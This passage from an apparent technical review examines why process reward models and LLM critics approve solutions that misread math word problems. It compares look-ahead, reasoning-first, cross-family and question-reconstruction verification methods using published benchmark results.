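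Planting errors reduces the risk that a labeller adopts the solver's misreading, because the right verdict is known before labelling starts. The explanation is less reliable than the verdict, because a teacher that missed the error at first has to justify a verdict it didn't reach on its own.

Few of the planted errors target misreadings. Of the 80,000 errors, 40,000 target consistency with earlier steps, 20,000 the validity of the step itself, 10,000 alignment with the problem and 10,000 the use of the step later on. The error types are calculation errors, logical errors, contradictions of earlier conclusions and drifting away from the objective. The last type describes PENS well, but no type specifically covers misreading a quantity, as in JACKET, or dropping a condition. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues matched the proportions to error frequencies estimated from PRM800K. The labels in PRM800K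 don't record why a step is wrong, so the estimate must rest on some further classification.

The second stage uses reinforcement learning on about 20,000 hard examples built from PRM800K. Solutions there often stop at the first error, so the teacher wrote continuations, and Zhang, Jiao and colleagues kept those that ended in a wrong answer. GPRM judges each example eight times. Attempt $k$ earns a reward $r^{(k)}$ of 1 if its verdict matches the label and 0 if not, and training reinforces it according to how far it beats the average:

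$$A^{(k)} = r^{(k)} - \frac{1}{8}\sum_{j=1}^{8} r^{(j)}$$

If three of the eight verdicts are right, those three get 0.625 and the other five get −0.375. If all eight are wrong, they all get 0 and GPRM learns nothing from the example. A misreading that GPRM approves every time therefore has no effect at this stage, at least until training on other examples makes GPRM catch it occasionally. This stage raised the score of the smaller, 4-billion-parameter GPRM from 72.9 to 73.9 on PRMBench and from 72.3 to 74.3 on ProcessBench.

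### Most of the gain is in locating errors

The main result is that GPRM misplaces the first error less often when its input includes later steps. Without those steps, it located 49.2% of first errors correctly, put 37.6% in the wrong place and missed 13.2%. With them, the share it put in the wrong place fell to 15.7%.

The 13.2% matters most for solutions like JACKET and PENS, because an evaluator that misses the error approves the solution, whereas one that flags the wrong line still rejects it. On ProcessBench, the published versions of GPRM located the first error in 67% to 71% of wrong solutions, when each part of the benchmark is weighted by its number of wrong solutions. If the 15.7% comes from the same benchmark, roughly 13% to 18% of errors still went unnoticed. Later steps would then have helped GPRM locate errors more accurately without reducing the number of false positives.

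Zhang, Jiao and colleagues attribute the fall in misplacement largely to detours. A solver may try something that looks wrong but later leads to progress, and an evaluator that can't see the later steps flags the detour as the first error. This is a real problem for evaluators of long, exploratory solutions, but it leads them to reject good steps rather than approve bad ones such as misreadings.

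The detour explanation may not fit ProcessBench well. Zheng and colleagues generated its solutions with Qwen and Llama models from 2024, and the wrong ones average only five to nine steps, which leaves little room for false starts. GPRM's training isn't designed to cover repaired mistakes either, since both ways of making examples produce errors whose effects persist. A simpler possibility is that later steps help GPRM identify which of several doubtful lines made the solution go wrong.

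The paper also reports what happened when parts of GPRM were missing, using the version from the first stage of training:

| Version | PRMBench | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9 | 72.3 |
| Without later steps | 71.6 | 56.3 |
| Without verdicts on earlier steps | 69.8 | 61.1 |
| Without either | 66.2 | 57.0 |
| Without the self-check | 68.7 | 62.9 |
| Without the alignment check | 69.9 | 64.7 |

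Removing later steps lowered scores by 16.0 points on ProcessBench, where an evaluator gets credit for a wrong solution only if it finds the exact line of the error, but by only 1.3 points on PRMBench. This fits the idea that later steps mainly help evaluators locate errors.

The alignment check is the part of GPRM closest to a test for misreadings, and removing it lowered scores by 3.0 and 7.6 points on the two benchmarks. That is encouraging, but it's hard to tell which errors the check was catching, because ProcessBench doesn't label error types and dropping any check also shortens the analysis that GPRM writes before its verdict. Removing the self-check, which has little to do with how the solver read the problem, lowered scores more on both benchmarks. Comparing a step with the question doesn't require seeing later steps, so a gain from the alignment check isn't evidence that evaluators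 need to see more of the solution.

### Evaluators that do as well with less

If missing context were the main fault, evaluators without later steps should do clearly worse, but on ProcessBench they don't. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GenPRM*, trained GenPRM-7B to analyse each step from the earlier steps and its own earlier analyses, and it scored 74.3, the same as GPRM. GPRM is smaller, however, and is well ahead on PRMBench (73.9 against 67.4). A larger GPRM with 14 billion parameters reached 75.8 on ProcessBench.

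The PRM that PRISM later retrained scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, a result the GPRM paper does not include. That is less than a point below the smaller GPRM, although the PRM is not given later steps and generates no analysis. On GSM8K, whose word problems most resemble JACKET and PENS, the PRM scored about 82 and GPRM scored 73.1.

An evaluator that sees the whole solution can still do poorly. Zheng and colleagues prompted general-purpose models to read a complete solution and name the first wrong step. One of them, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, scored 19.9. The same model scored 56.5 after they trained it on PRM800K as an ordinary PRM, which scores each step without seeing later ones. But OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model also prompted with complete solutions, scored 87.9. Seeing the whole solution helps some models more than others, and training can make up for not seeing later steps.

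### When later steps make a misreading look right

Looking ahead also raises the question of how to judge a mistake the solver later repairs. Xie and colleagues count such a step as wrong. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues want GPRM to accept a step that looks flawed if later reasoning uses and validates it. The two positions are compatible only if an evaluator can tell a useful detour from an error the solver happened to fix.

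In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) instead use labels to handle repaired mistakes. Their labels distinguish steps that carry an earlier error forward from steps no longer affected by it. They used a language model to label 1.7 million examples and trained a PRM on them. This addresses detours without giving the PRM any later steps.

Misreadings are especially hard for the look-ahead check to catch, because later steps are often consistent with them. In JACKET, the solver treats 16 as the discount and then adds it back, which would be correct if 16 were the discount. An evaluator that checks whether later steps use the 16 reasonably could easily conclude that they do. Seeing more of the solution helps only if the evaluator compares it with the question.

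### The price of looking ahead

GPRM can't judge a possible next step until the solver has finished the solution. It therefore can't score a half-finished solution during a search, unlike the ordinary PRMs that Li and colleagues describe.

In the search that Zhang, Jiao and colleagues tested, the solver writes eight complete solutions that share the steps accepted so far. GPRM judges the next step in each, and the search keeps one that GPRM judges correct. The solver then writes eight new endings from that step. This search used 71.7% more tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) and took 42% longer than scoring eight single steps directly. Average accuracy across six sets of problems rose from 48.6% to 55.0%.

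For finished solutions, the later steps already exist, so using them added only 9.6% to the number of tokens, though the time per problem again rose by 42%. The average gain across PRMBench and ProcessBench is probably closer to 9 points than the 11 the paper reports. Its score of 61.6 for GPRM without later steps matches the ablation that also removes the earlier verdicts. Removing only the later steps gives an average of 64.0.

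Judging a step by one possible ending also makes the verdict depend on luck. The ending gives grounds for rejecting the line $42/6 = 7$ if the solver stops there and answers 7, but for accepting the same line if the solver goes on to 24. GPRM's verdict therefore resembles a rollout label based on a single continuation, but without an answer key to check the ending.

### BiPRM: reading the solution backwards

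A cheaper way to use later steps is to score the solution twice, once in each direction. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model*, call their version BiPRM. One pass scores each step from the question and the earlier steps, as usual. The other presents the steps in reverse order, so it scores each one from the question and the later steps. A small added network then chooses a weight $\sigma_t$ between 0 and 1 for each step:

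$$r_t = \sigma_t\, r_t^{\text{forward}} + (1-\sigma_t)\, r_t^{\text{backward}}$$

BiPRM nearly doubles the computation, but the two passes can run in parallel, so scoring takes only about 5% longer. With a small model trained on Math-Shepherd's labels, average F1 on ProcessBench rose from 24.6 to 30.2. The improvement seems to come from combining the two directions, not just from having two scores, because BiPRM also selected better solutions than pairs of PRMs that process the steps in the same direction.

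The paper's main example is more revealing than its averages. A sequence starts at $a_1 = 1$ and follows the rule $a_{n+1} = 2a_n + 1$. The solution correctly calculates the next terms as 3, 7 and 15, but then proposes the formula $a_n = 2n-1$, which gives 5 for the third term instead of 7, and claims to prove it by induction. The forward pass, which takes the question and the entire solution as input, scores the final line 0.99, while the backward pass scores it 0.08.

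Zhang, Gao and colleagues present this as a success for wider context, but for the final line the backward pass has less context than the forward pass. No steps follow that line, so the backward pass receives only the question and the conclusion. It could compare the two without a persuasive but faulty argument in its input. This is one example, and its error isn't a misreading, but the same comparison would be the right test for PENS, where the question is how many pens and the answer is a number of bags.

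BiPRM doesn't always use that comparison well. Here the network gave the backward score about 90% of the weight, and the combined score was 0.17. On average, though, it gives the forward pass more weight towards the end of a solution, where the error in PENS is.

Another example shows the danger of judging a step by how well later steps follow from it. A solution simplifies $\pi r^2/(2\pi r) = 20$ to $r^2/r = 20$, losing the 2, and then correctly derives $r = 20$ from that line. The backward pass gives the faulty line 0.63, the forward pass gives it 0.01, and the combined score is 0.18. A misreading followed by consistent working could inflate the backward score in the same way.

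### CRM: the outcome enters only through training

Conditional Reward Modeling (CRM) scores each step without access to later steps, although the GPRM paper groups it with BiPRM as a method that uses future or global information. In *Linking Process to Outcome*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025) train CRM to estimate $h(t)$, the probability that step $t$ makes the right answer unreachable, given that the earlier steps did not. Multiplying $1-h(t)$ across all $T$ steps, as in the product rule for step scores, gives $S(T)$, the probability that the solution is still sound at the end.

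CRM calculates each $h(t)$ from the question and the first $t$ steps. The training loss links a step to the ending by raising $S(T)$ for solutions with right answers and lowering it for the others. A further term trains CRM to identify the first wrong step.

That further term is essential. When CRM chose among 128 solutions for each of 500 MATH problems, it was right 56.6% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 47.6% with only a tenth of the labels for the first wrong step, and to 38.2% with none. An ordinary PRM trained on the same data got 54.6%. CRM's results are therefore stronger evidence for the value of good labels than for the value of later steps.

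### How much context is enough?

Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, varied the amount of context more directly, using 200 model-written proofs for competition problems. When the evaluator was given only the problem and the step it was judging, it found fewer errors than when it was given the whole solution, and fewer of its objections were right. Part of this gap arises because the benchmark counts a step as wrong if it inherits an earlier error, and an evaluator can't detect that without the earlier steps.

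Showing the evaluator the whole solution at every step made it cautious, and this method took about 56 calls per solution to find as many errors as one call that judged all the steps together. The best method instead rewrote the proof as short blocks, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument, and checked them separately. Another call then reviewed the objections and matched them to the original steps. Barkallah and colleagues argue that models judge less reliably as their input grows, so a block with the right premises can be better than the full text. They did not compare showing the steps so far with showing the whole solution, which is the comparison that matters most for GPRM.

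A block can be valid even when the solver has misread the problem. Suppose a block for the variant of PENS has the premises that Maya has 60 pens and needs 66, and concludes that she needs 6 more. The conclusion follows, but the mistake is in a premise, and a faithful rewriting of the solution will preserve it. An evaluator can find the mistake only by comparing the block with the original problem.

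For research-level proofs, Barkallah and colleagues added a separate step before the main check to verify that the statement proved is the one assigned. They also added this step to the competing method, so their results don't show how many errors the step caught.

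## The view that an evaluator must reason before it scores

An evaluator can be given the question and every step and still fail to work out whether the steps match the question. To reject the first line of JACKET, it has to work out which price the 80 dollars refers to, and then which price the discount applies to. An ordinary PRM has to do this in the single pass that produces its score, while a reasoning critic can write down each inference and use it in the next one.

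Some researchers think evaluators approve misreadings because they score before they reason. The strongest version of this claim is that an evaluator can catch conceptual errors if it analyzes the solution first, but not otherwise. Three critics from 2025 apply the idea by writing an analysis before they score. They use small models that newer ones now outperform, so their results are useful mainly as evidence of what the written analysis adds.

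### R-PRM: asking where each number came from

In *R-PRM*, She, Liu and colleagues (2025) train a critic to write five short analyses before judging a step. The critic reviews the earlier steps, explains what the current step does, traces the source of the data, checks for consistency and checks the calculation.

The check on data sources is the most likely to catch the error in JACKET. For each number, the critic has to name the part of the question or the earlier step that supplied it, and decide whether the current step uses it in the same sense. In $0.20 \times 80 = 16$, the 80 comes from a sentence about the price after the discount, but the step treats it as the original price.

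Instructions for other critics can omit this check. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) includes a "strict grader" prompt that tells the model to quote a few sentences at a time and look for faulty inferences, unjustified claims and informal arguments. A critic could follow that prompt carefully without checking whether 80 dollars was the original price.

To train R-PRM, She and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B write four analyses of each PRM800K example. They kept the analyses whose verdicts matched the human labels and trained a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate them. A second round of training taught the model to prefer analyses that reached the right verdict over ones that didn't. To score a step, the model writes ten analyses of it and averages their probabilities of "yes".

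An ordinary PRM trained from the same 7-billion-parameter model on the same human labels has an average F1 of 56.5 on ProcessBench. R-PRM reached 65.2 after its first round of training and 70.4 after its second. (She et al. report an average of 58.5 for the ordinary PRM, but the four scores they list average 56.5.) R-PRM was also trained on analyses written by a larger model, although that model scored only 58.0 as a critic. The gain was much smaller when the two evaluators chose among eight solutions. R-PRM chose a correct solution 49.6% of the time, compared with 47.7% for the ordinary PRM.

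The paper's main example is a solution that skips a check. The problem is to find the smallest two-digit prime that is not an emirp, which the paper defines as an integer whose digits form a prime when reversed. The solution goes through the primes in order, notes that 19 is prime, and moves on to 23 without reversing 19. It answers 23 because 32 is not prime. The right answer is 19, because its reversal, 91, is 7 × 13.

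Two ordinary PRMs scored the step about 23 at 0.99 and 0.86, while R-PRM scored it at 0.05. According to R-PRM's analysis, the step settled on 23 without checking the smaller primes. This omission resembles the missing 18 pens in the variant of PENS, but is easier to spot because the solution mentions 19 and then does nothing with it.

In another example, the solver takes a cube root incorrectly. The same two PRMs gave that step 0.94 and 0.87, and R-PRM gave it 0.30. Writing an analysis evidently helps with algebra too, so R-PRM's gain isn't specific to misreadings.

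In its strongest form, the claim that an evaluator must reason before it scores is also overstated. The PRM that gave 0.99 to the step about 23 scores 73.5 on ProcessBench, higher than R-PRM, though it was trained on many more labels. On GSM8K's word problems, both models found the first error in 72.0% of wrong solutions, and R-PRM rejected more of the correct ones.

### GenPRM: an analysis and a program

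GenPRM, the critic from Zhao and colleagues, analyzes each step, then writes a short Python program to test it. GenPRM judges the step after receiving the program's output.

Its training labels are rollout labels with a useful correction. Zhao and colleagues divide the solver's chance of success after a step by its chance before the step, and label the step correct if the ratio is at least 0.8. Suppose a solver gets JACKET right 90% of the time from the start, but only 37.5% of the time after the misread first line. The ratio is 0.42, so the line is labeled incorrect, whereas the ordinary hard rule would label it correct. A sound step in a difficult problem might lower the chance only from 40% to 37.5%, a ratio of 0.94, so it is still labeled correct.

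The reasoning model QwQ-32B then wrote the analyses and programs. Zhao and colleagues discarded every solution where the rollout labels and a model judge disagreed about any step. This removed about half of the solutions and left 23,000 training examples.

With one analysis per step, GenPRM scored 75.2 on ProcessBench. A model trained on the same examples to immediately answer "yes" or "no" scored 60.0. This is strong evidence that writing an analysis before scoring helps, although GenPRM also learned from analyses written by QwQ-32B, which scores 83.7 on its own. A majority vote over eight analyses raised GenPRM's score to 80.5.

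Most of the improvement came from the written analysis. With eight votes, the fully trained critic scored 79.3 when it wrote only the analysis, 79.9 when it also wrote the program, and 80.5 when the program ran. This is what one would expect if the hard part is deciding what to test. In JACKET, the result depends entirely on which test the critic writes:

| Test in the program | Result | Assumption about the discount |
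|---|---|---|
| 0.20 × 80 = 16 | true | none |
| 96 − 0.20 × 80 = 80 | true | a fifth of the sale price |
| 96 − 0.20 × 96 = 80 | false, since the left side is 76.80 | a fifth of the original price |

The middle test is the most worrying. It looks like a proper check because it works back from the answer to the price in the problem, but it contains the solver's misreading, so the program confirms the wrong answer. Running code guards against a critic's own arithmetic errors, but it can expose the solver's misreading only if the critic has interpreted the problem correctly.

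### ThinkPRM: one long examination of the solution

In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) start from models that already write long chains of reasoning. Their critic, ThinkPRM, checks a solution in one continuous text, marking each step correct or incorrect and often stopping to reconsider. In their printed example, it accepts a claim about the surface area of a block with a corner cut out, questions it, considers the block's shape, and accepts it again.

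Simply prompting such models to act as critics worked badly. Small changes to the wording of the instructions could change the F1 score by 3 or 4 points. Some models solved the problem from scratch and never gave a verdict on the solution, and others repeated themselves until they reached the length limit.

A small amount of training mostly fixed this. Khalifa and colleagues had QwQ-32B-Preview check solutions from PRM800K, then trained a critic on 1,000 checks of moderate length in which every verdict matched the human label. These checks contain about 8,000 step labels, roughly 1% of PRM800K. On the two hardest parts of ProcessBench, the critic scored up to 8 F1 points higher than an ordinary PRM built from the same base model and trained on 712,000 labels.

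When the critics guided the choice of solutions, ThinkPRM's advantage came mainly on difficult competition problems. That advantage could come from following long arguments better, without any improvement in reading the question. It may therefore not extend to JACKET and PENS, which are easy to solve once understood.

Khalifa and colleagues also found that ThinkPRM can judge a solution too early: once it has marked one step wrong, it becomes more likely to mark later steps wrong. The opposite could happen with a misreading, where accepting one step makes the model more likely to accept the steps that follow. In the surface-area example, ThinkPRM accepts the third step because it follows from the second, which works because the second is right. A critic could accept the second line of JACKET in the same way, as a human labeller might.

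All three critics learned from analyses selected for having correct verdicts. If an analysis correctly rejected a line but gave a bad reason, the selection would still keep it as a good example. Writing an analysis also takes computation, which both Khalifa and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues list as a limitation.

### What if the critic misreads the problem too?

If an evaluator misreads the problem, its analysis will rest on that misreading. Suppose the solver and the evaluator both take "a 20% discount" to mean 20% of the only price in the problem. The evaluator will reproduce the solver's working, with each sentence supporting the next, and approve the solution. A user who reads the analysis may trust the answer more than if they had seen only a score.

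There are two reasons to expect a critic to repeat the solver's mistake. The critic and solver may be similar models that tend to misread the same problems, and the critic sees the solver's interpretation before forming its own.

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied how the similarity between solver and verifier affects verification. They tested 37 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on nine benchmarks, including GSM8K, competition mathematics, logic puzzles and tests of scientific and general knowledge. Each verifier wrote out its reasoning and then judged an answer correct or incorrect. They measured a verifier's usefulness as the share of accepted answers that were right, minus the share of all the solver's answers that were right. If a solver is right 60% of the time and 75% of the answers a verifier accepts are right, the gain is 15 points.

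Models that were better at solving problems tended to accept more wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but had a slight tendency to accept fewer from other families. Lu and colleagues also found that, among 108 pairs of models from different families, verifiers accepted more wrong answers and brought smaller gains when the text of their own solutions resembled the solver's.

These are correlations, and similar wording doesn't prove that two models misread problems in the same way. The mistakes of capable solvers may be harder for anyone to catch. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that the verifier Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% from the stronger Qwen3-32B. The two Qwen models are related, but nearly all 15 verifiers in the study had more trouble with stronger solvers.

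Zhou and colleagues' explanation fits JACKET well. Weaker solvers often contradict themselves, and a verifier can find those contradictions. Stronger solvers may make an early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it.

There is also some evidence from programming about how well models judge their own work. In exploratory tests, Zhang (2026, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*) found that two frontier models were poor at assessing their own wrong programs that had passed a test suite.

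### A wrong solution influences the next attempt

The other worry is that seeing a faulty solution makes a model more likely to repeat its mistake. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 11 models on eight tasks in mathematics, science, general knowledge, code and puzzles. Each model solved problems either from scratch or after receiving one or two wrong solutions, with instructions to verify each one before writing its own.

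Accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 percentage points. These are the results for 21 problems from a 2025 university-run competition for school students, chosen because capable models sometimes got them right and sometimes wrong:

| Model | Right, from scratch | Right, after one wrong solution |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 84.8% |
| Nemotron-32B | 80.4% | 65.5% |
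| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.0% | 48.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.6% | 20.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 49.7% | 36.9% |

The strongest models lost little, and newer ones may lose even less. Cheng and colleagues tested the proprietary models only on competition mathematics, where Gemini 3 Pro already scored close to perfect.

To see whether the models were copying the faulty reasoning, Cheng and colleagues used a puzzle that involves combining four numbers to make 24. Any solution can be drawn as a tree of operations, so they could count how many changes turn one solution into another. After seeing a wrong solution, the models wrote solutions that were closer to it in structure than those they wrote without seeing it.

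Telling a model that the earlier solution was wrong did not remove the effect. Even when GPT-OSS-20B had correctly judged the earlier solution wrong, it solved only about 34% of the competition problems, though the Nemotron models often recovered after making the same judgment.

This experiment measures how well models solve problems, whereas a critic has to judge solutions. A critic could correctly reject JACKET even if it couldn't then solve the problem itself. But Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers often work out their own answer to compare with the solver's. If a critic does this after reading JACKET, and the solution leads it to answer 96 too, the two answers will match and the critic will approve. Contextual drag could therefore plausibly cause false positives, but Cheng and colleagues did not measure how often this happens.

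### A critic from another family

One reply is to choose a verifier unlike the solver. Lu and colleagues found the largest gains when the two came from different model families and the smallest when a model verified its own answers. They recommend against using strong reasoning models this way, partly because such models already check their work while solving. Qwen3 models did so in 96% of their solutions, compared with 1–2% for the older Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models.

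Models from different families may still misread a problem in the same way. Lu and colleagues count Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 as separate families, although the same company developed both. More importantly, some problems are easy to misread in a particular way. Taking 20% of the visible price is a natural mistake, and models from different companies may well make it for the same reason people do.

### Solving the problem before reading the solution

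Another reply is to have the critic solve the problem before it sees the solution. If it had already written $0.80p = 80$, it would have a different interpretation to compare with the solution's $0.20 \times 80 = 16$. The solver can't influence this first reading, but the two may still share a tendency to misread the problem in the same way. Solving first will seldom help if the wording is so misleading that the critic makes the solver's mistake in 90% of independent attempts, but it will help more often if that rate is 20%.

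Two designs from 2026 partly meet the requirement that an evaluator reason before it scores. The verifier in *ODSA* (2026) receives the problem and the proposed answer, but not the working. Its instructions are to assume the answer is wrong, substitute it into the problem's conditions, and check that it answers exactly what the problem asks. It solves the problem itself only if it can't refute the answer. Substitution can show that 96 is the wrong answer to JACKET. It can also rule out 7 for PENS, since 7 more pens would give Maya 49, enough for only 8 full bags when she needs 11. But without the working, the verifier can't identify which step went wrong.

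*Solver Agent* (2026), a system for calculations in theoretical physics, keeps the working but gives its reviewers separate tools so they can rederive quantities themselves. The reviewer of a single step receives only that step and the earlier entries it depends on. Another reviewer works back from the final answer to the problem statement. In PENS, this would lead it to the confusion of bags with pens.

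Solving the problem independently creates a new risk, because the verifier's own answer may be wrong. Zhou and colleagues found that when verifiers rejected correct solutions to hard problems, 39.1% of the rejections contained a mistake in the verifier's own answer. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026) describes the same risk in systems that revise their answers, where a verifier that simply writes another fluent solution can replace a right answer with a wrong one.

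As a remedy, the paper requires a concrete inconsistency before any change, and it records arithmetic mismatches separately from conflicts with the problem's conditions. If a critic gets 100 for JACKET and the solver gets 96, the disagreement alone doesn't show which answer is right, but substituting both into the problem does, provided the critic takes the discount from the original price.

Researchers could run a simple, direct test of whether solving the problem first helps a critic catch misreadings. They would give the critic the same misread solutions with and without having it solve the problem on its own first, and count how many it approved each way. They could also compare the critic's interpretation of the problem with the solution's, for example by reconstructing the question from the solution.

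### Frontier models as critics in 2026

Current models reason far better than the 2025 critics, but they still approve many flawed arguments. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, gave models 888 proofs of university-level results, written by other models and checked by experts. A critic had to judge each proof and explain its verdict. The last column counts only rejections whose explanations agreed sufficiently with the experts':

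| Critic | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

Claude Opus 4.8 approved more than 60% of the invalid proofs. Kong and colleagues made the set deliberately difficult by keeping proofs on which an earlier verifier gave inconsistent verdicts, so this rate would overstate the error on ordinary solutions.

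Few of the approved errors appear to be misreadings. Of 112 invalid proofs that GPT-5.5 approved, 11 had an error of strategy, a category that covers misinterpreting the problem and pursuing the wrong objective. When GPT-5.5 wrote proofs itself, such errors accounted for 41 of its 94 failures. Calculating how often GPT-5.5 detects strategy errors would require knowing how many invalid proofs in the set had them.

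Kong and colleagues' own verifier rejected 67.3% of invalid proofs when they trained it with rewards only for the right verdict, and 72.1% when they also rewarded a sound explanation. This gap, shown in the last two columns, supports the earlier worry about selecting analyses only for their verdicts.

A common safeguard is to run the critic several times and accept a solution only if it passes every time. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) requires five passes. It reports that its verifier seldom misses critical errors, but gives no figures. Kong and colleagues measured the effect on 94 proofs held out of training. Their final verifier rejected 77.0% of the invalid proofs when run once and 85.0% when a proof had to pass eight times.

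If each pass had an independent 23% chance of missing an error, all eight would miss it in fewer than one invalid proof in 100,000. They missed it in 15%, so most of the misses must have been ones the verifier repeated. Repeated passes catch occasional lapses, but a critic that consistently misreads "after a 20% discount" will approve the JACKET solution all eight times.

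## The view that the reading of the problem needs its own check

Because repeated checks can share the same misreading, some researchers separate the question of whether the reasoning is valid from the question of whether the solver understood the problem. A step-by-step check tends to merge the two. On this view, evaluators approve JACKET and PENS because they test the reasoning but not the understanding. They propose an extra check that compares the solver's reading of the problem with the problem itself.

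### Right answers to other problems

Let $Q$ be the problem and $R$ the solver's reading of it. Each consists of conditions and a question. The solution has steps $s_1, \dots, s_n$, and the last one states the answer.

1. Suppose every step follows from the reading and the earlier steps, so that $R, s_1, \dots, s_{i-1} \vdash s_i$ for each $i$. (The symbol $\vdash$ means "proves".)
2. Then $R \vdash s_n$: the answer follows from the reading alone, because every step traces back to $R$.
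3. If $R$ matches $Q$, the answer is right for $Q$. If $R$ doesn't match, the answer is right for $R$, and it is right for $Q$ only by luck.

Checking the inferences between steps can establish the first line and therefore the second, but no matter how accurate the check is, it can't establish that $R$ matches $Q$. In JACKET, $R$ includes the condition that the discount was a fifth of 80 dollars, which makes 96 correct under $R$. In PENS, the question under $R$ is how many bags Maya can fill, and the answer to that question is 7.

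Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, encountered this problem with a checker for symbolic mathematics. The checker got all 42 of its test cases right, but the language model whose work it was checking sometimes gave it the wrong subproblems to verify.

The derivation shows that something has to compare $R$ with $Q$, but not that the comparison needs its own stage. Most evaluators have the question in their input, so they can do more than check inferences. R-PRM, for example, traces each number back to its source while it analyses a step. The case for a separate stage depends on the further claim that an evaluator tends to adopt the solver's reading while working through a solution.

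### Where a step scorer has nothing to mark

A step scorer is most likely to catch a misreading when the solution states it explicitly. If JACKET began with "The discount was 20% of 80 dollars", the scorer could compare that sentence with the question and reject it.

The variant of PENS gives a scorer much less evidence of the misreading, because the solution never mentions the 18 pens that Maya gave away. Logically, ignoring a condition can't make a false conclusion follow from the rest. The conclusion that Maya needs 6 more pens follows only if she still has all 60, so the solver has replaced a condition of the problem with an assumption, and the solution states neither. A scorer could still penalise $66 - 60 = 6$, but it would first have to detect, without a cue in the solution, that the solution omits something in the question.

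### RCoT: rebuilding the question from the solution

Question reconstruction makes the solver's reading explicit, so an evaluator can compare it with the problem. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2023) developed it in *RCoT* as a four-stage method for a language model to correct its own solutions.

First, the model receives the solution without the problem, some worked examples, and an instruction to "give the concrete prompt (problem) that can generate this answer". Without the problem, the model can't fill in whatever the solver overlooked.

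In the second stage, the model splits the original problem and the rebuilt one into lists of conditions.

The third stage compares the original problem with the rebuilt one. For each original condition, the model decides whether it can be deduced from the rebuilt list. If not, the solver overlooked or altered it. The model then checks each rebuilt condition against the original list, and if it can't be deduced, the solver invented it. For lists of $m$ and $n$ conditions, this takes $m+n$ comparisons. (The paper gives the number as $nm$, but its prompts compare one condition with a whole list.) In a final comparison, the model checks whether the two problems pose the same question.

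If the model finds no difference, RCoT keeps the solution. Otherwise, in the fourth stage, the model is told that the solution is wrong, receives a list of the differences and writes a new solution.

In one of the paper's examples, Lana has 72 nickels and puts them in stacks of 8. The solution uses stacks of 5, divides 72 by 5 and gives 14 as the answer. The rebuilt problem has Lana making piles of 5, so comparing it with the original reveals an overlooked condition (stacks of 8) and an invented one (piles of 5). The revised solution gives the right answer, 9.

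An evaluator needs only the first three stages, since its job is to reject the solution and not to repair it.

### JACKET and PENS rebuilt

These are the problems one would expect a model to rebuild from the three solutions:

| Solution | Likely rebuilt problem | Difference from the original |
|---|---|---|
| JACKET | A jacket costs 80 dollars and its price rises by 20%. What is the new price? | an invented price rise, a missing discount and a different question |
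| PENS | Maya buys 5 boxes of 12 pens, gives away 18 and packs the rest in bags of 6. How many bags can she fill? | a different question |
| PENS, missing step | Maya buys 5 boxes of 12 pens. How many more does she need to fill 11 bags of 6? | the 18 pens she gave away |

The last row shows the main advantage over scoring steps. The 18 pens are missing from the solution but are in the list of original conditions, so the comparison has to include them.

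Reconstruction can also fail when the solution is interpreted too charitably. If the JACKET solution included the line "to find the original price, we add back the 20% discount", a model might rebuild the original problem word for word. The two problems would then match, and the check would miss the misreading.

At least one example in the paper avoids this trap. A mailman delivers 4 pieces of junk mail to each house in 81 blocks of 12 houses. The problem asks how many pieces he delivers in each block, but the solution multiplies all three numbers and concludes that he needs 3,888 pieces "in each block". The rebuilt problem asks for the total, so the reconstruction followed the calculation rather than the wording of the last line.

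The comparison can also flag correct solutions. In one problem, Rebecca has 9 eggs, 99 bananas and 27 marbles, and wants to split the eggs into groups of 3. A correct solution doesn't need to mention the bananas, so a rebuilt problem would leave them out and the comparison could report an overlooked condition. Xue and colleagues try to prevent this by telling the model to leave out conditions that don't affect the calculation. But the model then has to identify which conditions matter, and a model that treats Maya's 18 pens as irrelevant would leave them out as well.

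### What RCoT achieved

Xue and colleagues tested RCoT in 2023 with ChatGPT and a much weaker open model on seven sets of problems. AQuA consists of multiple-choice algebra questions and Date of questions about calendar dates. The rest are word problems. These are the percentages of right answers when the models received no worked examples of solutions:

| Problem set | ChatGPT | ChatGPT with RCoT | LLaMA-13B-Chat | LLaMA-13B-Chat with RCoT |
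|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.0 | 82.0 | 36.9 | 39.8 |
| AQuA | 51.3 | 55.5 | 27.2 | 31.9 |
| Date | 66.7 | 71.7 | 52.4 | 55.3 |
| SVAMP | 76.7 | 79.6 | 38.6 | 41.1 |
| AddSub | 85.2 | 87.1 | 66.7 | 67.4 |
| ASDiv | 84.3 | 86.0 | 52.2 | 53.0 |
| SingleEq | 90.3 | 91.4 | 62.6 | 63.5 |

The gains are small but appear on every set. Simply telling ChatGPT to double-check its answers had almost no effect on GSM8K and lowered its score on AQuA to 42.7%.

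RCoT used about ten times as many tokens as writing one solution. A majority vote over 30 solutions used about as many tokens as running RCoT three times, and the average scores were close, at 83.5% for the vote and 84.5% for RCoT.

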